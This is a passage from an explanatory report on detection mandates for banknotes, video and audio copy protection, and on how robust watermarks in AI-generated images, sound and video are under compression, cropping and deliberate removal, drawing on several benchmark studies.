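Home computers were harder to cover, because people scan, edit and print with products from different companies. In May 2000 the central bank governors of the G10, a group of large industrial economies, authorised a system for these products. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, a working group of central banks and banknote printers, developed it as the Counterfeit Deterrence System. Digimarc, a watermarking company, wrote the detector. According to Currency News, the detector checks for a Digimarc watermark in the note's artwork, so the central banks embed the mark themselves.

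The public learned of the system in January 2004, amid reports that Photoshop CS, the new version of Adobe's image editor, would not open pictures of banknotes. Murdoch and Laurie (2004), in *The Convergence of Anti-Counterfeiting and Computer Security*, also found the detector in the rival editor Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard's printer software and Canon's scanner software.

### What researchers learned about the secret detector

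Adobe and Jasc, the maker of Paint Shop Pro, said they had no access to the detector's source code or to details of how it worked. Murdoch studied the detector by generating altered images and recording which ones the editors refused. He found that it did not depend on the five circles. It accepted one image that contained all the known circles and refused another in which he had blanked them out. Part of a note was enough to trigger the detector, and some areas of the design triggered it more readily than others.

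Murdoch never managed to produce a false positive, but small changes to a banknote image could prevent detection. He concluded that the designers preferred to miss some banknotes rather than block images of other things.

The editors opened ordinary pictures quickly and refused unaltered banknote images after a short wait. Borderline images took a few seconds longer, whether they were accepted or refused. Murdoch inferred from these times that the detector runs a series of tests, with the slower and presumably more accurate ones last, and stops as soon as the combined score is clearly high or clearly low. With this design, people who never handle banknote images would avoid almost all the delay.

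By December 2004, less than a year after the public heard of the system, Murdoch and Laurie had used debugging tools to follow parts of the calculation inside the software. The system's secrecy had partly failed because anyone who bought an editor also received a copy of the detector to examine. Murdoch expected that a skilled person could disable the detector fairly easily. He and Laurie accepted that this might not matter if the central banks only wanted to deter casual counterfeiters, much as Verance wanted Cinavia to deter casual viewers of pirated films.

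### Why the makers agreed

The central banks charged nothing for the code. In Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004), a Federal Reserve spokeswoman said the bank had asked the industry for help, but confidentiality agreements prevented her from saying how many companies had accepted. Adobe says on its support page, *Photoshop and CDS*, that it included the detector at the central banks' request.

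The central banks say manufacturers adopted the detector because they recognised the harm counterfeiting does to their customers and the public. This is partly convincing, since nobody reimburses a shopkeeper who accepts a forged note, as the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* points out. But it probably mattered as much that the detector has few drawbacks for customers. Few of them need a detailed picture of a banknote, and the central banks offer approved images to those who have a lawful use for one. The group also says that the detector cannot track users and does not noticeably affect how a product performs.

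Makers could also refuse a bad detector, whereas Blu-ray manufacturers had to accept Verance's. Adobe said it had turned down earlier versions of the detector because their false positive rate was unacceptable, and Photoshop received a better one.

Companies faced some pressure to cooperate. In October 2003, before the public knew about the detector, the European Central Bank (ECB) announced a consultation on making such technology compulsory. The proposed law would have covered equipment and software sold in the European Union that could capture, transfer or manipulate digital images for counterfeiting. The bank was still pressing for it in mid-2004, according to The Irish Times' *ECB wants rules to deter PC banknote forgery*. Some companies may have cooperated because they expected the law to require it eventually, though none appears to have said so.

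Murdoch and Laurie asked whether such a law would cover GIMP (a free image editor), the core of the Linux operating system, or the compiler that programmers use to build other software. Developers could not lawfully add a closed detector to programs under the GPL, a common free-software licence that requires them to share the source code. If the central banks published the detector's code instead, a counterfeiter could delete it from the program.

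The European Union does not seem to have adopted the proposal, and the central banks still describe the system as voluntary. Even so, the group grew from 27 member banks in 2004 to 35 by the time it extended Digimarc's contract to the end of 2029, as Currency News reported. The European Central Bank (2025) confirmed in a legal opinion that the group still supports and uses such systems. In the same opinion, the bank welcomed European efforts against counterfeiting threats from AI but did not propose putting the detector into image generators.

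It is unclear how much counterfeiting the system has prevented. The ECB removed about 307,000 forged euro notes from circulation in the first half of 2004, compared with 311,000 a year earlier. This fall of about 1 per cent in the system's first months could have had many causes.

### Video recorders that had to keep a weakness

Analogue video recorders responded to a copy-protection signal before any law required it. A recorder's automatic gain control adjusts the strength of the incoming signal so that recordings have the right brightness. The company Macrovision added strong pulses to parts of the signal that a television does not display. The pulses make the gain control weaken the picture signal, which leaves the copy dim and unstable. The original tape still looks normal on most televisions.

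The technique worked only as long as manufacturers kept building recorders with that weakness. In 1998, Congress required them to do so in section 1201(k) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, codified in *Circumvention of copyright protection systems* (2011). Subsection (k) is an exception, for one kind of machine, to the act's general rule that manufacturers need not design products to respond to protection measures.

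From April 2000, nobody could make, import or sell a new VHS recorder in the United States unless it conformed to the gain-control technology. A recorder could conform either by detecting the signal and refusing to record, or by making a recording that was meaningfully distorted when played. Most makers therefore did not need to add a detector, because an ordinary gain control already spoiled the copy. Congress also immediately prohibited makers from redesigning a conforming VHS model so that it stopped conforming.

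Congress made the duty depend on sales for some recorders. Recorders for Beta, a rival tape format that had nearly disappeared, had to conform only once Americans bought 1,000 of them in a year. For 8mm recorders without a camera, the threshold was 20,000. Congress also exempted professional machines, second-hand machines and pictures that a camcorder took through its own lens.

Film companies also had to accept limits, as they later did under AACS. They could use the signal to block copying of rented or purchased tapes and of pay-per-view programmes. On subscription channels, they had to let viewers make a first recording but could block copies of it. They could not use the signal to restrict copying of free broadcasts.

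The law applied to a mature product made by a limited number of companies, and most of those products already responded as it required. But Congress defined a video recorder as a machine that records on tape in analogue form, so the law did not cover a computer or hard-disk recorder that digitised the same signal. The requirement lost most of its practical importance as people stopped buying videotape recorders.

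### Digital audio recorders and the computer

Congress had faced a similar problem with digital audio tape recorders, which appeared in the late 1980s and could make copies that did not deteriorate from one generation to the next. Record companies feared that people could make an unlimited chain of perfect copies from one purchased album.

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required every digital audio recorder to include the Serial Copy Management System or another system that worked in the same way (section 1002 of the U.S. Copyright Office's *Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*). A short code accompanies the digital sound and gives its copyright status and its generation, meaning whether it is an original or a copy. A recorder may make any number of copies of a protected original, but it must label each one as a copy, and other recorders will not copy those digitally.

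Unlike a watermark, the code is separate from the sound, so the recorder cannot act on it if the file or connection does not carry it. The system worked only if every device in the chain passed the code along.

Computers let people copy music without the copying controls. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player that received MP3 files from a computer and did not include the controls. The Recording Industry Association of America sued to stop it. A trial court refused to block sales, and the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that decision in June 1999 in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*.

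The court relied on the definitions in the act, according to *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia*, a summary by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. A device counted as a digital audio recorder only if it could copy a "digital music recording", either directly or from a transmission. Congress had defined that term to exclude any object that also held computer programs. The Rio could copy only from a hard drive, which holds programs, so the act did not cover it.

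The exclusion freed computer makers from the duty, but it also left copying by computer outside the act, and most music was soon copied that way. Gonzalez observed at the time, in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*, that MP3 compression and the internet allowed anyone with a computer to exchange music files. The act continued to bind makers of dedicated recorders while listeners moved to machines it did not cover.

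### The broadcast flag

Broadcasters transmit free digital television unencrypted so that anyone with a receiver can watch. They therefore had no decryption keys to withhold from manufacturers. Film companies argued that they would move their best programmes to pay television unless free broadcasts were protected against copying over the internet.

In November 2003 the FCC adopted their proposed remedy, the broadcast flag. This was a code in the digital broadcast, separate from the picture, which signalled that a receiver should not let the programme be redistributed freely. Any product built on or after 1 July 2005 that could receive digital broadcasts would have to recognise the flag. Broadcasters could choose whether to send it. According to Converge Digest, the rule did not cover DVD players, digital video recorders and computers without a digital tuner.

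Besides recognising the flag, the receiver had to protect the programme when passing it to another device. This was harder, because someone had to decide which protection methods were acceptable, and companies had already struggled to agree on that in industry negotiations. *Table A*, part of an industry report on the flag, lists the proposed methods and who opposed them. The major studios supported four established systems, and Philips objected to all four. The studios did not accept two methods from Philips or the software that Microsoft proposed. A company whose method was approved could expect other manufacturers to need it, so the dispute was partly about who would collect licence fees.

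Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to oppose the flag. Critics called it costly, ineffective and harmful to innovation. The FCC conceded that the threat of mass redistribution was not yet imminent. Two commissioners dissented in part because the rule allowed broadcasters to flag programmes already in the public domain. One also objected that it allowed flags on news.

Nine library and consumer organisations challenged the rule in court. To show that it would harm someone, they described a librarian at North Carolina State University who helped a lecturer put short clips from a Spanish-language talk show on a password-protected site for a distance-learning course. The FCC did not dispute that this was lawful, but the flag would probably have prevented it.

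The D.C. Circuit struck the rule down in *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005) on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the duty began. The FCC had no specific power to require the flag, so it relied on its "ancillary" jurisdiction, an implied power to support its other duties. That power covers only communication by wire or radio, and the judges held that the communication is over once the broadcast has arrived, which is before the receiver acts on the flag. They noted that Congress had passed separate laws in 1962 and 1982 to let the FCC regulate particular features of receivers, which would have been unnecessary if the FCC already had a general power over them.

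The judges ruled that the FCC could not impose the duty to recognise the flag without authority from Congress. They did not decide whether the flag conflicted with copyright law or whether the FCC had justified it properly. Congress could still have granted the FCC that authority or imposed the duty itself, but it did neither.

### The watermark bill of 2005

In December 2005, Representatives Sensenbrenner and Conyers introduced a bill to address a different gap, which let people make an unencrypted digital copy of a protected film by playing it and digitising the player's analogue output. The *Digital Transition Content Security Act of 2005* would have required most consumer devices that digitise analogue video to look for two signals.

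CGMS-A is a code that specifies how much copying is allowed, and it is easy to strip from the video. VEIL is a watermark in the picture, meant to reveal that someone had stripped the code. A device that found neither signal could record freely. If it found the watermark without the code, it had to treat the video as tampered with and "view only", which meant keeping no recording for longer than 90 minutes. Cinavia's Trusted Source Mark works on the same principle.

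The bill resembled the AACS licence in other ways. It limited how film companies could use the signals and required devices to resist commonly available tools. But its penalties were far higher. A court could award between $200 and $2,500 for each device, so a company that sold a million devices without detectors could owe at least $200 million, compared with $1 million under the AACS licence if the devices shared a design. Wilful violations for profit could also lead to five years in prison for a first offence.

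VEIL was an unlikely national standard because its developers had created it to send signals from televisions to toys, according to Sound & Vision's *Behind the VEIL*. The computer scientist Ed Felten asked its owner for the specification and was told he would have to pay $10,000 and promise not to discuss it, as he recounted in Princeton CITP's *Analog Hole Bill Would Impose a Secret Law* (2006). He would learn how the detector worked, but not how the mark was added to the video. Felten objected that nobody could publicly assess what the detector would cost or how often it would block lawful copying. Adobe, by comparison, was able to test the banknote detector and could return it.

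The bill would also have tied manufacturers to one supplier. If VEIL stopped working well, the director of the Patent and Trademark Office could have ordered improvements, but only to the same technology. Felten added that the bill would outlaw open-source digital recorders. The EFF, a digital rights group, attacked its controls on video converters in general.

The television company HBO supported the bill because manufacturers obeyed CGMS-A inconsistently. In Next TV's *Fire In the 'Analog Hole'*, an HBO executive argued that only legislation could create a level playing field. The House sent the bill to a subcommittee, and it never became law.

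### Why the banknote detector lasted

HBO's complaint helps explain why voluntary detection worked for banknotes and not for video. A recorder that ignores CGMS-A is more useful to many buyers than one that obeys it, so a company that cooperates may lose sales to one that does not. An image editor gains almost nothing by opening banknotes, so Adobe could include the detector without worrying about losing customers to a competitor.

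The central banks also had only banknotes to protect. They control the design of every genuine note, so they can put the mark in all of them, and honest people rarely need a high-quality copy. Television programmes and films have many lawful uses, including the Spanish course in North Carolina, and a flag or watermark does not indicate which use the device's owner intends. A detector for general media will therefore obstruct some legitimate copying even if it never makes a technical error.

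The small number of makers also helped, because the central banks could approach the leading manufacturers of scanners, printers and editing software individually. They did not need every free program to join if they only hoped to deter casual counterfeiters. Such gaps are a bigger problem for a legal mandate. Congress passed the two laws that named particular kinds of recorder, but people later copied music and video on computers those laws did not cover. The 2005 bill would have covered far more devices, which drew opposition from people who built or used general-purpose tools.

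Five cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, especially since the banknote system had all the advantages at once. The broadcast flag's failure has the clearest cause, because the court ruled against it on the sole ground that the FCC lacked authority. With that authority, the FCC would still have had to settle the dispute over approved protection methods and deal with viewers who gained nothing from the flag.

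## Whether marks in generated media survive re-encoding

A device can respond to a mark only if the mark is still readable when the file reaches it. Most generated pictures change after they leave the generator. For example, someone may post one to a social network, which shrinks and compresses it. A reader may then save it, crop it and send it through a messaging app, which compresses it again. Each step changes the pixels that carry the mark, even though nobody is trying to remove it.

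How much of a mark survives re-encoding depends partly on the embedding method. In generated media, either a neural network adds the mark to the finished file, or the generator embeds it while creating the file.

### Marks added by a neural network

Petrovic and other early designers chose the signal themselves and then built a detector to find it. Developers of recent marks instead train two neural networks together to create and read the signal. The encoder slightly changes a picture's pixels to carry a payload, and the decoder is trained to read the payload from the changed picture. During training, the developers randomly damage the picture before it reaches the decoder, for instance by compressing or cropping it, so that the networks learn changes that are still readable afterwards.

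In the notation of Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, training looks for an encoder f and a decoder g that make the average of

error( g(τ(f(x, c))), c )

as small as possible while keeping

d(x, f(x, c)) ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, c the payload and τ a random kind of damage. The function d measures how different the marked picture looks from the original, and ε is the largest difference the developers accept. A larger ε allows a more robust mark, but people are more likely to notice it, as with a higher strength in a spread-spectrum mark.

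The networks learn to withstand the kinds of damage used in training, so a mark can survive heavy compression but fail after a small rotation that its developers left out of training. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is particularly hard to train against because it rounds numbers off, and the training method cannot trace an error back through the rounding to the encoder. Some developers work around this by training with a mix of real JPEG compression and a smooth approximation of it.

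SynthID is Google's family of marks, and by October 2025 the company had applied the image version to more than ten billion pictures and video frames. According to Gowal and colleagues, who developed the image version, its encoder works on the finished picture. Google chose this approach so that the same mark could cover all its present and future generators. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead describes SynthID as a mark made during generation. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but pictures already in circulation keep their marks, so detectors will eventually have to recognise several versions of the mark.

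### Marks carried by the generator's sampling

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from a grid of random numbers and turn this noise into a picture over many small steps. Some marks hide a signal in the starting noise. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 image marks, includes several of this kind. Tree-Ring puts a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the noise. Gaussian Shading uses the payload to choose which part of the usual bell curve each random number comes from. In the simplest version, a 1 produces a positive number and a 0 a negative one. If the noise has 16,384 numbers, each bit of a 256-bit payload can control 64 of them.

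The detector runs the generator's steps approximately in reverse to estimate the starting noise, then checks that noise for the signal. This can be slow, and a phone that checked every incoming picture would have to run much of an image generator each time. Cameras and ordinary editing programs cannot add such a mark, because they work on pictures that already exist.

Stable Signature (2023) retrains the last stage of the generator, which produces the pixels, so that every picture carries the same 48-bit payload. An ordinary decoder can read this payload, so the reversal is unnecessary.

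### How matching bits become a verdict

Suppose a detector reads 48 bits from a picture and compares them with the payload it expects. In an unmarked picture each bit should match by luck half the time, so about 24 will match. The chance that at least k of n bits match is

P = [C(n, k) + C(n, k+1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. If the detector requires 41 matches out of 48, chance alone passes about 3 unmarked pictures in 10 million.

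Re-encoding a marked picture causes errors in some of the bits read from its mark. If each bit has a 90 per cent chance of being read correctly, about 90 per cent of marked pictures will have at least 41 matching bits. If that chance falls to 75 per cent, only about 6 per cent will.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but a badly compressed picture tends to lose many bits at once. If half of the pictures keep every bit and the other half keep only 80 per cent, the average bit accuracy is still 90 per cent, but the share of pictures that pass falls from 90 to about 61 per cent. The average bit accuracy that many studies report is therefore not enough to work out how many pictures a detector will recognise.

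A longer payload tolerates a larger share of errors. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, calculated how many bits must match to keep the chance of a false match below one in a million. They work for a provenance company and tested marks that others had developed. The last column below applies their thresholds to files in which each bit has a 75 per cent chance of being right.

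| Payload | Matches required | Marked files that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 30 | 0.7% |
| 100 bits | 74 | 64% |
| 256 bits | 167 | Over 99.9% |

However, the extra bits have to share the same picture, and adding more eventually makes each one too weak. ChunkySeal carries 1,024 bits and PixelSeal carries 256. After moderate JPEG compression, 94 per cent of ChunkySeal's pictures passed the test, compared with all of PixelSeal's.

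The test also requires the detector to have the expected payload in advance. That would be easy if every generator used the same fixed pattern to mean "made by AI". If each company or user had a separate payload, the detector would have to try them all, and checking a picture against 1,000 48-bit payloads raises the chance of a false match from 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 10,000.

Some detectors instead accept any payload that looks valid. TrustMark, an image mark, includes spare bits that let its decoder correct a few errors, and the decoder reports a mark whenever the correction succeeds. Random bits are sometimes close enough to a valid payload to be corrected into one. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded 85 unmarked pictures in four versions each. Depending on the TrustMark variant, the decoder reported a mark in at least one version of 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of the pictures. There were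 no false matches when the decoded payload had to match an expected one.

### Whether the stated false positive rates are real

The formula treats the bits from an unmarked picture as fair coin flips, an assumption that Gowal and colleagues consider usually wrong. For example, a decoder may read a 1 more often than a 0 from certain kinds of picture. Abud and colleagues tested the assumption for TrustMark with 100,000 unmarked photographs. The bits were not perfectly independent or fair, but detection rates based on the formula differed only slightly from those based on the photographs. The comparison used a false positive rate of one in a thousand, so it gives less assurance about a rate of one in a million.

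Google avoids the assumption by comparing each picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked. It calculates

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

and reports a mark only if p is small enough. With 9,999 unmarked pictures, the smallest possible p is 1 in 10,000, so a rate of one in a million takes about a million pictures. Google can make the same comparison with marked pictures and let the detector abstain when the result is unclear. Cinavia had no such third answer, since a player has to either continue or interrupt the film.

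Small tests can give a misleading false-positive rate. *Latent Watermarks under Generative Editing* (2026) set detection thresholds for several sampling-based marks with only 100 unmarked pictures, aiming for 1 per cent false positives. On 500 new pictures the rate was 1.7 per cent for Tree-Ring and 3.4 per cent for PRC, another mark in the starting noise. Even a small test with no false positives proves little. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a detector would have to make no mistakes on 3,688 independent items to show, with the usual statistical confidence, that its false-positive rate is below one in a thousand.

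### Compressing, shrinking and cropping pictures

JPEG has a quality setting, and lower numbers discard more detail. Kazempourradi and colleagues treated quality 75, a common default, as the minimum a useful mark should survive. At their default strengths, PixelSeal, Video Seal and TrustMark passed the one-in-a-million test on every picture at this setting. PixelSeal's decoder recovered the whole 256-bit payload from only 76.5 per cent of the pictures, whereas TrustMark's error correction restored the message every time.

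DWT-DCT, a method that predates neural marks, read 51.8 per cent of its bits correctly, barely better than guessing, and only about 1 per cent of its pictures passed. Gowal and colleagues report that Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had recently revived the popularity of this family of marks by using them. A company can therefore mark everything it generates this way and still leave almost nothing to detect after one ordinary save.

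Marks survive JPEG compression better in large pictures than in small ones. Abud and colleagues applied JPEG at quality 50 to pictures carrying 24 neural and traditional marks. On average, decoders read 80 per cent of the bits correctly in pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, and 93 per cent in pictures of about 2,040 by 1,300. Most decoders shrink a picture to a fixed size before reading it, which averages out much of the compression damage in a large picture but not in a small one. Thumbnails and previews are therefore harder to check than the originals.

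The sampling-based mark in *Reject and Report* (2026) also usually survived moderate processing. Its detector accepted 96.9 per cent of marked pictures after JPEG compression at quality 70 and 99.4 per cent after their width and height were halved. The rate fell to 91.0 per cent after blurring and 88.3 per cent after a median filter, which smooths out small details.

Cropping caused far more failures. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to the central quarter of their area, half of each side, TrustMark and Video Seal fell to chance. PixelSeal, at a slightly reduced strength, still read 82.6 per cent of its bits, above its 65 per cent threshold. Watermark Anything, which looks for the mark separately at each pixel, read 96.4 per cent. Abud and colleagues likewise found that rotation by 30 degrees defeated many marks that survived compression, because it moved parts of the signal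 away from where the decoder looked for them.

### Google's results for SynthID

Neither benchmark includes SynthID, so the evidence for it comes from Google. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, which has a 136-bit payload and is meant for partner companies, on 10,000 photographs of 512 by 512 pixels. They applied 30 kinds of processing, first at random strengths and then at the most severe strength they considered reasonable. They set each detector's threshold to average 0.1 per cent false positives at the severe strengths.

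| Mark | Detected, random strength | Detected, severe strength | Detected, severe geometric changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 99.98% | 99.72% | 99.97% |
| Watermark Anything | 90.6% | 83.4% | 76.0% |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 88.8% | 76.8% | 51.7% |
| TrustMark-Q | 78.8% | 68.8% | 25.8% |
| StegaStamp | 72.5% | 66.7% | 15.6% |

Google chose the 30 kinds of processing itself and developed SynthID to withstand them, while the other developers had trained for different lists. This probably exaggerates SynthID's lead. The figures still suggest that a mark can survive cropping and rotation if its developer trains for them.

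The photographs were also easier to watermark than some of what people generate. Logos in a few flat colours, pixel art and sparse drawings have little texture to hide a signal in. Gowal and colleagues mention that a company can choose not to mark nearly uniform pictures, in which case every detector will miss them.

A false positive rate of 0.1 per cent is also high for a device that checks everything. If a billion unmarked pictures passed through such a detector, it would report a mark in a million of them. If 1 per cent of all pictures carried a mark and the detector found nearly every one, about one report in eleven would be wrong. That might be tolerable if a phone only added a small caption that the owner could dispute, but hardly if it blocked the file.

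### Screenshots, borders and uploads

Kazempourradi and colleagues also tested TrustMark against 35 kinds of processing that people commonly apply to product photographs and social media pictures. The decoder recovered the exact message from 62 per cent of the copies. It did fairly well with noise, text or emoji over the picture, and a simulated photograph of the picture taken at an angle. It failed on screenshots, large crops and pictures inset in another photograph.

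Adding a border or a meme caption could also defeat detection. It leaves the original pixels largely intact but moves the picture within the frame, so the detector looks in the wrong places. The same probably happens with a screenshot that includes the app around the picture. Trimming the screenshot to the picture leaves mostly a change of size, which marks survive much better. A detector could search for the picture inside the frame or first correct its position, as a separate tool called SyncSeal does. Each extra position the detector tries takes time and adds another chance of a false match.

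None of these tests involved uploading files to a real platform. Kazempourradi and colleagues imitated a social network by shrinking the picture, saving it as JPEG at quality 70 and trimming the edges. The closest equivalent in Google's tests is a group of combined changes. When these were applied at severe strength, SynthID-O's detector found 98.1 per cent of marks and TrustMark's found about 21 per cent. Real platforms may use other settings and change them without notice. *Who Gets Flagged?* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual benchmarks omit the processing on WeChat and LINE, two messaging services popular in Asia.

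A picture may also pass through a second AI tool that adds its own mark. Abud and colleagues found that most marks remained readable after a different method added another, but that most neural marks disappeared when the same method marked the picture again. The same method would be reused if every company adopted one standard mark, as the film studios did with Cinavia. The second marking would then erase a payload naming the first generator, but the picture would still carry a shared "made by AI" payload.

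### Speech and music

In a systematic study, *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine audio marks and tested each on speech and music, using 22 kinds of distortion in 109 settings. No mark survived all of them. Some of the distortions were deliberate attacks, such as having an AI system repeat the words in another voice, so this result alone does not show that ordinary handling defeats every mark. But the study also covers playing a sound aloud and recording it again, which none of the nine developers had shown their mark could survive. Cinavia's designers had to plan for this because people record films in cinemas with camcorders.

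Conventional compression is much less of a problem. AudioSeal, a neural mark developed at Meta, carries 16 bits, and its detector checks for the mark at each moment of the recording. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested it on 46 clips, mostly speech. After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second, the decoder recovered all 16 bits from 97.8 per cent of the files. For WavMark, which also carries 16 bits, the figure was 100 per cent. Results for AAC, the format common in phones and online video, were similar even at 64 kilobits per second.

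A newer version of AudioSeal, designed to mark sound as it streams, did equally well with MP3, but its accuracy fell to chance when the sound was resampled to 8,000 samples per second, the rate of a traditional telephone call. That rate can only carry frequencies below 4,000 hertz, and the newer version puts most of its signal between about 4,000 and 6,000 hertz. The original version puts its signal mainly below 2,000 hertz, and 99.9 per cent of its bits could still be read after the same resampling.

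AudioSeal did far worse in Kazempourradi and colleagues' broader set of 20 tests, which included background music, echoes, short excerpts and compression at 24 kilobits per second with Opus, a format many calling and messaging apps use. The detector had to find the mark in at least half of the recording and read all 16 bits correctly, and it did so for only 24 per cent of the copies. It always failed in the four tests that changed the pitch, tempo or speed, and it succeeded for only about 30 per cent of the copies in the other 16. A detector that checked only for the presence of a mark, without reading the payload, might have done better.

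Results can also vary with the speaker's language. Nemecek and colleagues describe AudioMarkBench, a 2024 benchmark covering 25 languages. Detectors missed marks at unusual rates in Georgian and Esperanto, depending on the mark and the processing. Most other tests use English speech, so a device maker relying on them would not know how its detector performs for many of its customers.

### Codecs that rebuild the sound

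MP3, AAC and Opus mostly keep a simplified version of the original sound. In a neural codec, by contrast, one network converts each brief stretch of sound into a few entries from a learned list, and another generates new sound from those entries. If the codec describes 75 stretches a second with 80 bits each, it stores 6,000 bits per second, compared with 768,000 for an uncompressed mono recording at 48,000 samples a second.

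MP3 and neural codecs both tend to discard a mark because listeners do not notice it. MP3 usually leaves some of the signal, which a detector can find by averaging over a longer recording. A neural codec uses its few bits for features such as the words and the character of the voice, and the second network fills in fine details that merely sound plausible, so averaging cannot recover a mark that the codec did not store.

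Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test neural audio codecs, so the nearest evidence in the same benchmarks comes from pictures. Abud and colleagues passed marked pictures through networks that compress and rebuild them, which badly damaged most marks added after generation. Marks carried by the generator's sampling generally survived better, probably because they affect the larger structure that the network tries to preserve. A developer can also include such a codec when training a mark, as Google did with some networks that rebuild pictures. The mark then has to change something that the codec keeps, which makes it harder to hide.

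### Video and the benefit of many frames

Many frames of a marked video carry the same payload. The decoders for Video Seal and PixelSeal score each bit in each frame, average the scores over the clip, and then decide whether the bit is a 1 or a 0. If a bit is right in 75 per cent of frames and the errors are independent, averaging nine frames raises this to about 98 per cent, and averaging 25 raises it to more than 99.9 per cent. The real gain is smaller, because neighbouring frames look alike and video compression copies parts of one frame into the next, along with any damage.

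Kazempourradi and colleagues compressed six high-definition clips of 2.5 seconds each in the H.264 video format, at a constant rate factor of 23. This setting aims for steady quality and lets the bitrate vary with the scene, and higher numbers mean stronger compression. At their default strengths, Video Seal's decoder read 98.6 per cent of the bits and PixelSeal's read 98.4 per cent. All six clips passed the one-in-a-million test for both marks, although only four yielded the complete payload.

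Doubling the strength raised the accuracy to almost 100 per cent but made the picture visibly worse. PixelSeal's score on VMAF, a 100-point scale of video quality, fell from 95.5 to 86.0. Increasing the strength further did not help. At more than five times its default strength, Video Seal read only 95.4 per cent of the bits correctly, perhaps because the compression distorted the stronger signal and the decoder had not been trained on such a signal.

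In another test, the team put five-second clips through 24 kinds of processing, including H.265, a more efficient successor to H.264. Video Seal passed in 92 per cent of cases. It survived crops and rotations that defeated many picture marks, but failed when the video appeared as a small inset in another video, and on a few simulated screen recordings. The tests did not include AV1, a newer format that large streaming services use. Like H.265, AV1 removes detail that viewers are unlikely to notice, but the H.265 results may not apply to it.

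The detection result can also depend on the machine that runs the detector. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded the same compressed files on a server and on a laptop with a different type of processor, and some bits differed because the two machines converted colours slightly differently. This would rarely matter for a clip that scores far above the detection threshold. But a licensor that wanted reproducible pass-or-fail tests, as AACS LA did for players, would have to specify the colour conversion as well as the detector.

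### The measurements side by side

The studies used different files and measures, so the rows below are not a ranking. "Passed" means enough bits matched to keep the expected false positive rate below one in a million.

| Medium and mark | Processing | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture, SynthID-O | 30 kinds, random strength | 99.98% detected at 0.1% false positives | Gowal and colleagues |
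| Picture, TrustMark-Q | JPEG, quality 75 | 100% passed | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Picture, average of 24 marks | JPEG, quality 50 | 80% of bits right in small pictures, 93% in large ones | Abud and colleagues |
| Picture, sampling-based mark | Half width and height | 99.4% accepted | *Reject and Report* |
| Picture, Video Seal | Crop to a quarter of the area | 50% of bits right, equal to chance | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
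| Sound, AudioSeal | MP3, 128 kilobits per second | 97.8% of payloads fully recovered | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Sound, AudioSeal | 20 kinds, including noise and excerpts | 24% of payloads fully recovered | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Video, Video Seal | H.264, rate factor 23 | All 6 clips passed | Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Video, Video Seal | 24 kinds, including crops and rotations | 92% passed | Kazempourradi and colleagues |

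### Seconds of material instead of hours

Cinavia's designers had far more sound to work with, since a two-hour film is 900 times as long as an eight-second generated clip. Averaging over the whole film would give a mark of equal strength a 30-fold advantage, the square root of 900. The difference in payload adds to this advantage, since Verance's mark for DVD-Audio had five seconds of sound for each bit, while a 16-bit mark in an eight-second clip has half a second.

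A film's length also protects Cinavia against false positives, because a player acts only after finding the mark in many separate intervals. An eight-second clip is a small fraction of one interval, so its detector has to be reliable on a single reading. Longer payloads partly make up for this, because 41 matching bits out of 48 are convincing in one reading. Four bits match by chance once in 16 attempts, so a detector that relied on them alone would need repeated readings.

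Pictures have much more room for those bits than sound does. A 512 by 512 picture has about as many pixels as five and a half seconds of sound has samples. Ten seconds of high-definition video at 24 frames a second contain almost 500 million pixels, more than the 346 million samples in one channel of a two-hour soundtrack. Many of those pixels repeat from frame to frame, but their number helps explain why Video Seal's 256 bits can survive compression in a clip of a few seconds.

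A short voice recording has none of these advantages. A 16-bit mark in a three-second message has less than a fifth of a second for each bit, and the messaging app may compress the message heavily before anyone hears it.

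## Deliberate removal, forged marks and who may hold the detector

Developers can train a mark to survive the processing they expect, but someone who wants the mark gone can look for a change they did not expect. Training minimises the average error over many kinds of processing τ. To resist an attacker, developers would have to minimise the worst case,

max over τ of error( g(τ(f(x, c))), c )

where τ can be any change that leaves the picture usable. Gowal and colleagues describe this kind of training as largely unsolved. Google trained SynthID to resist attackers who know little about the detector and have limited computing power, and otherwise tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. Detectors in every phone would give attackers far more to work with.

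### The impossibility argument

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, argue that no mark on generated content can resist a determined attacker. They call a mark strong if nobody with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the content's quality, and weak if it resists only a specified list of changes. They prove that, under two assumptions, strong marks are impossible.

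One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still as good a response to the original request. Zhang and colleagues consider this realistic because judging is usually easier than creating, and the attacker could even ask the generator to do the judging. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a fair chance of preserving quality. It must also be possible to turn one good response into almost any other by repeating such changes a practical number of times.

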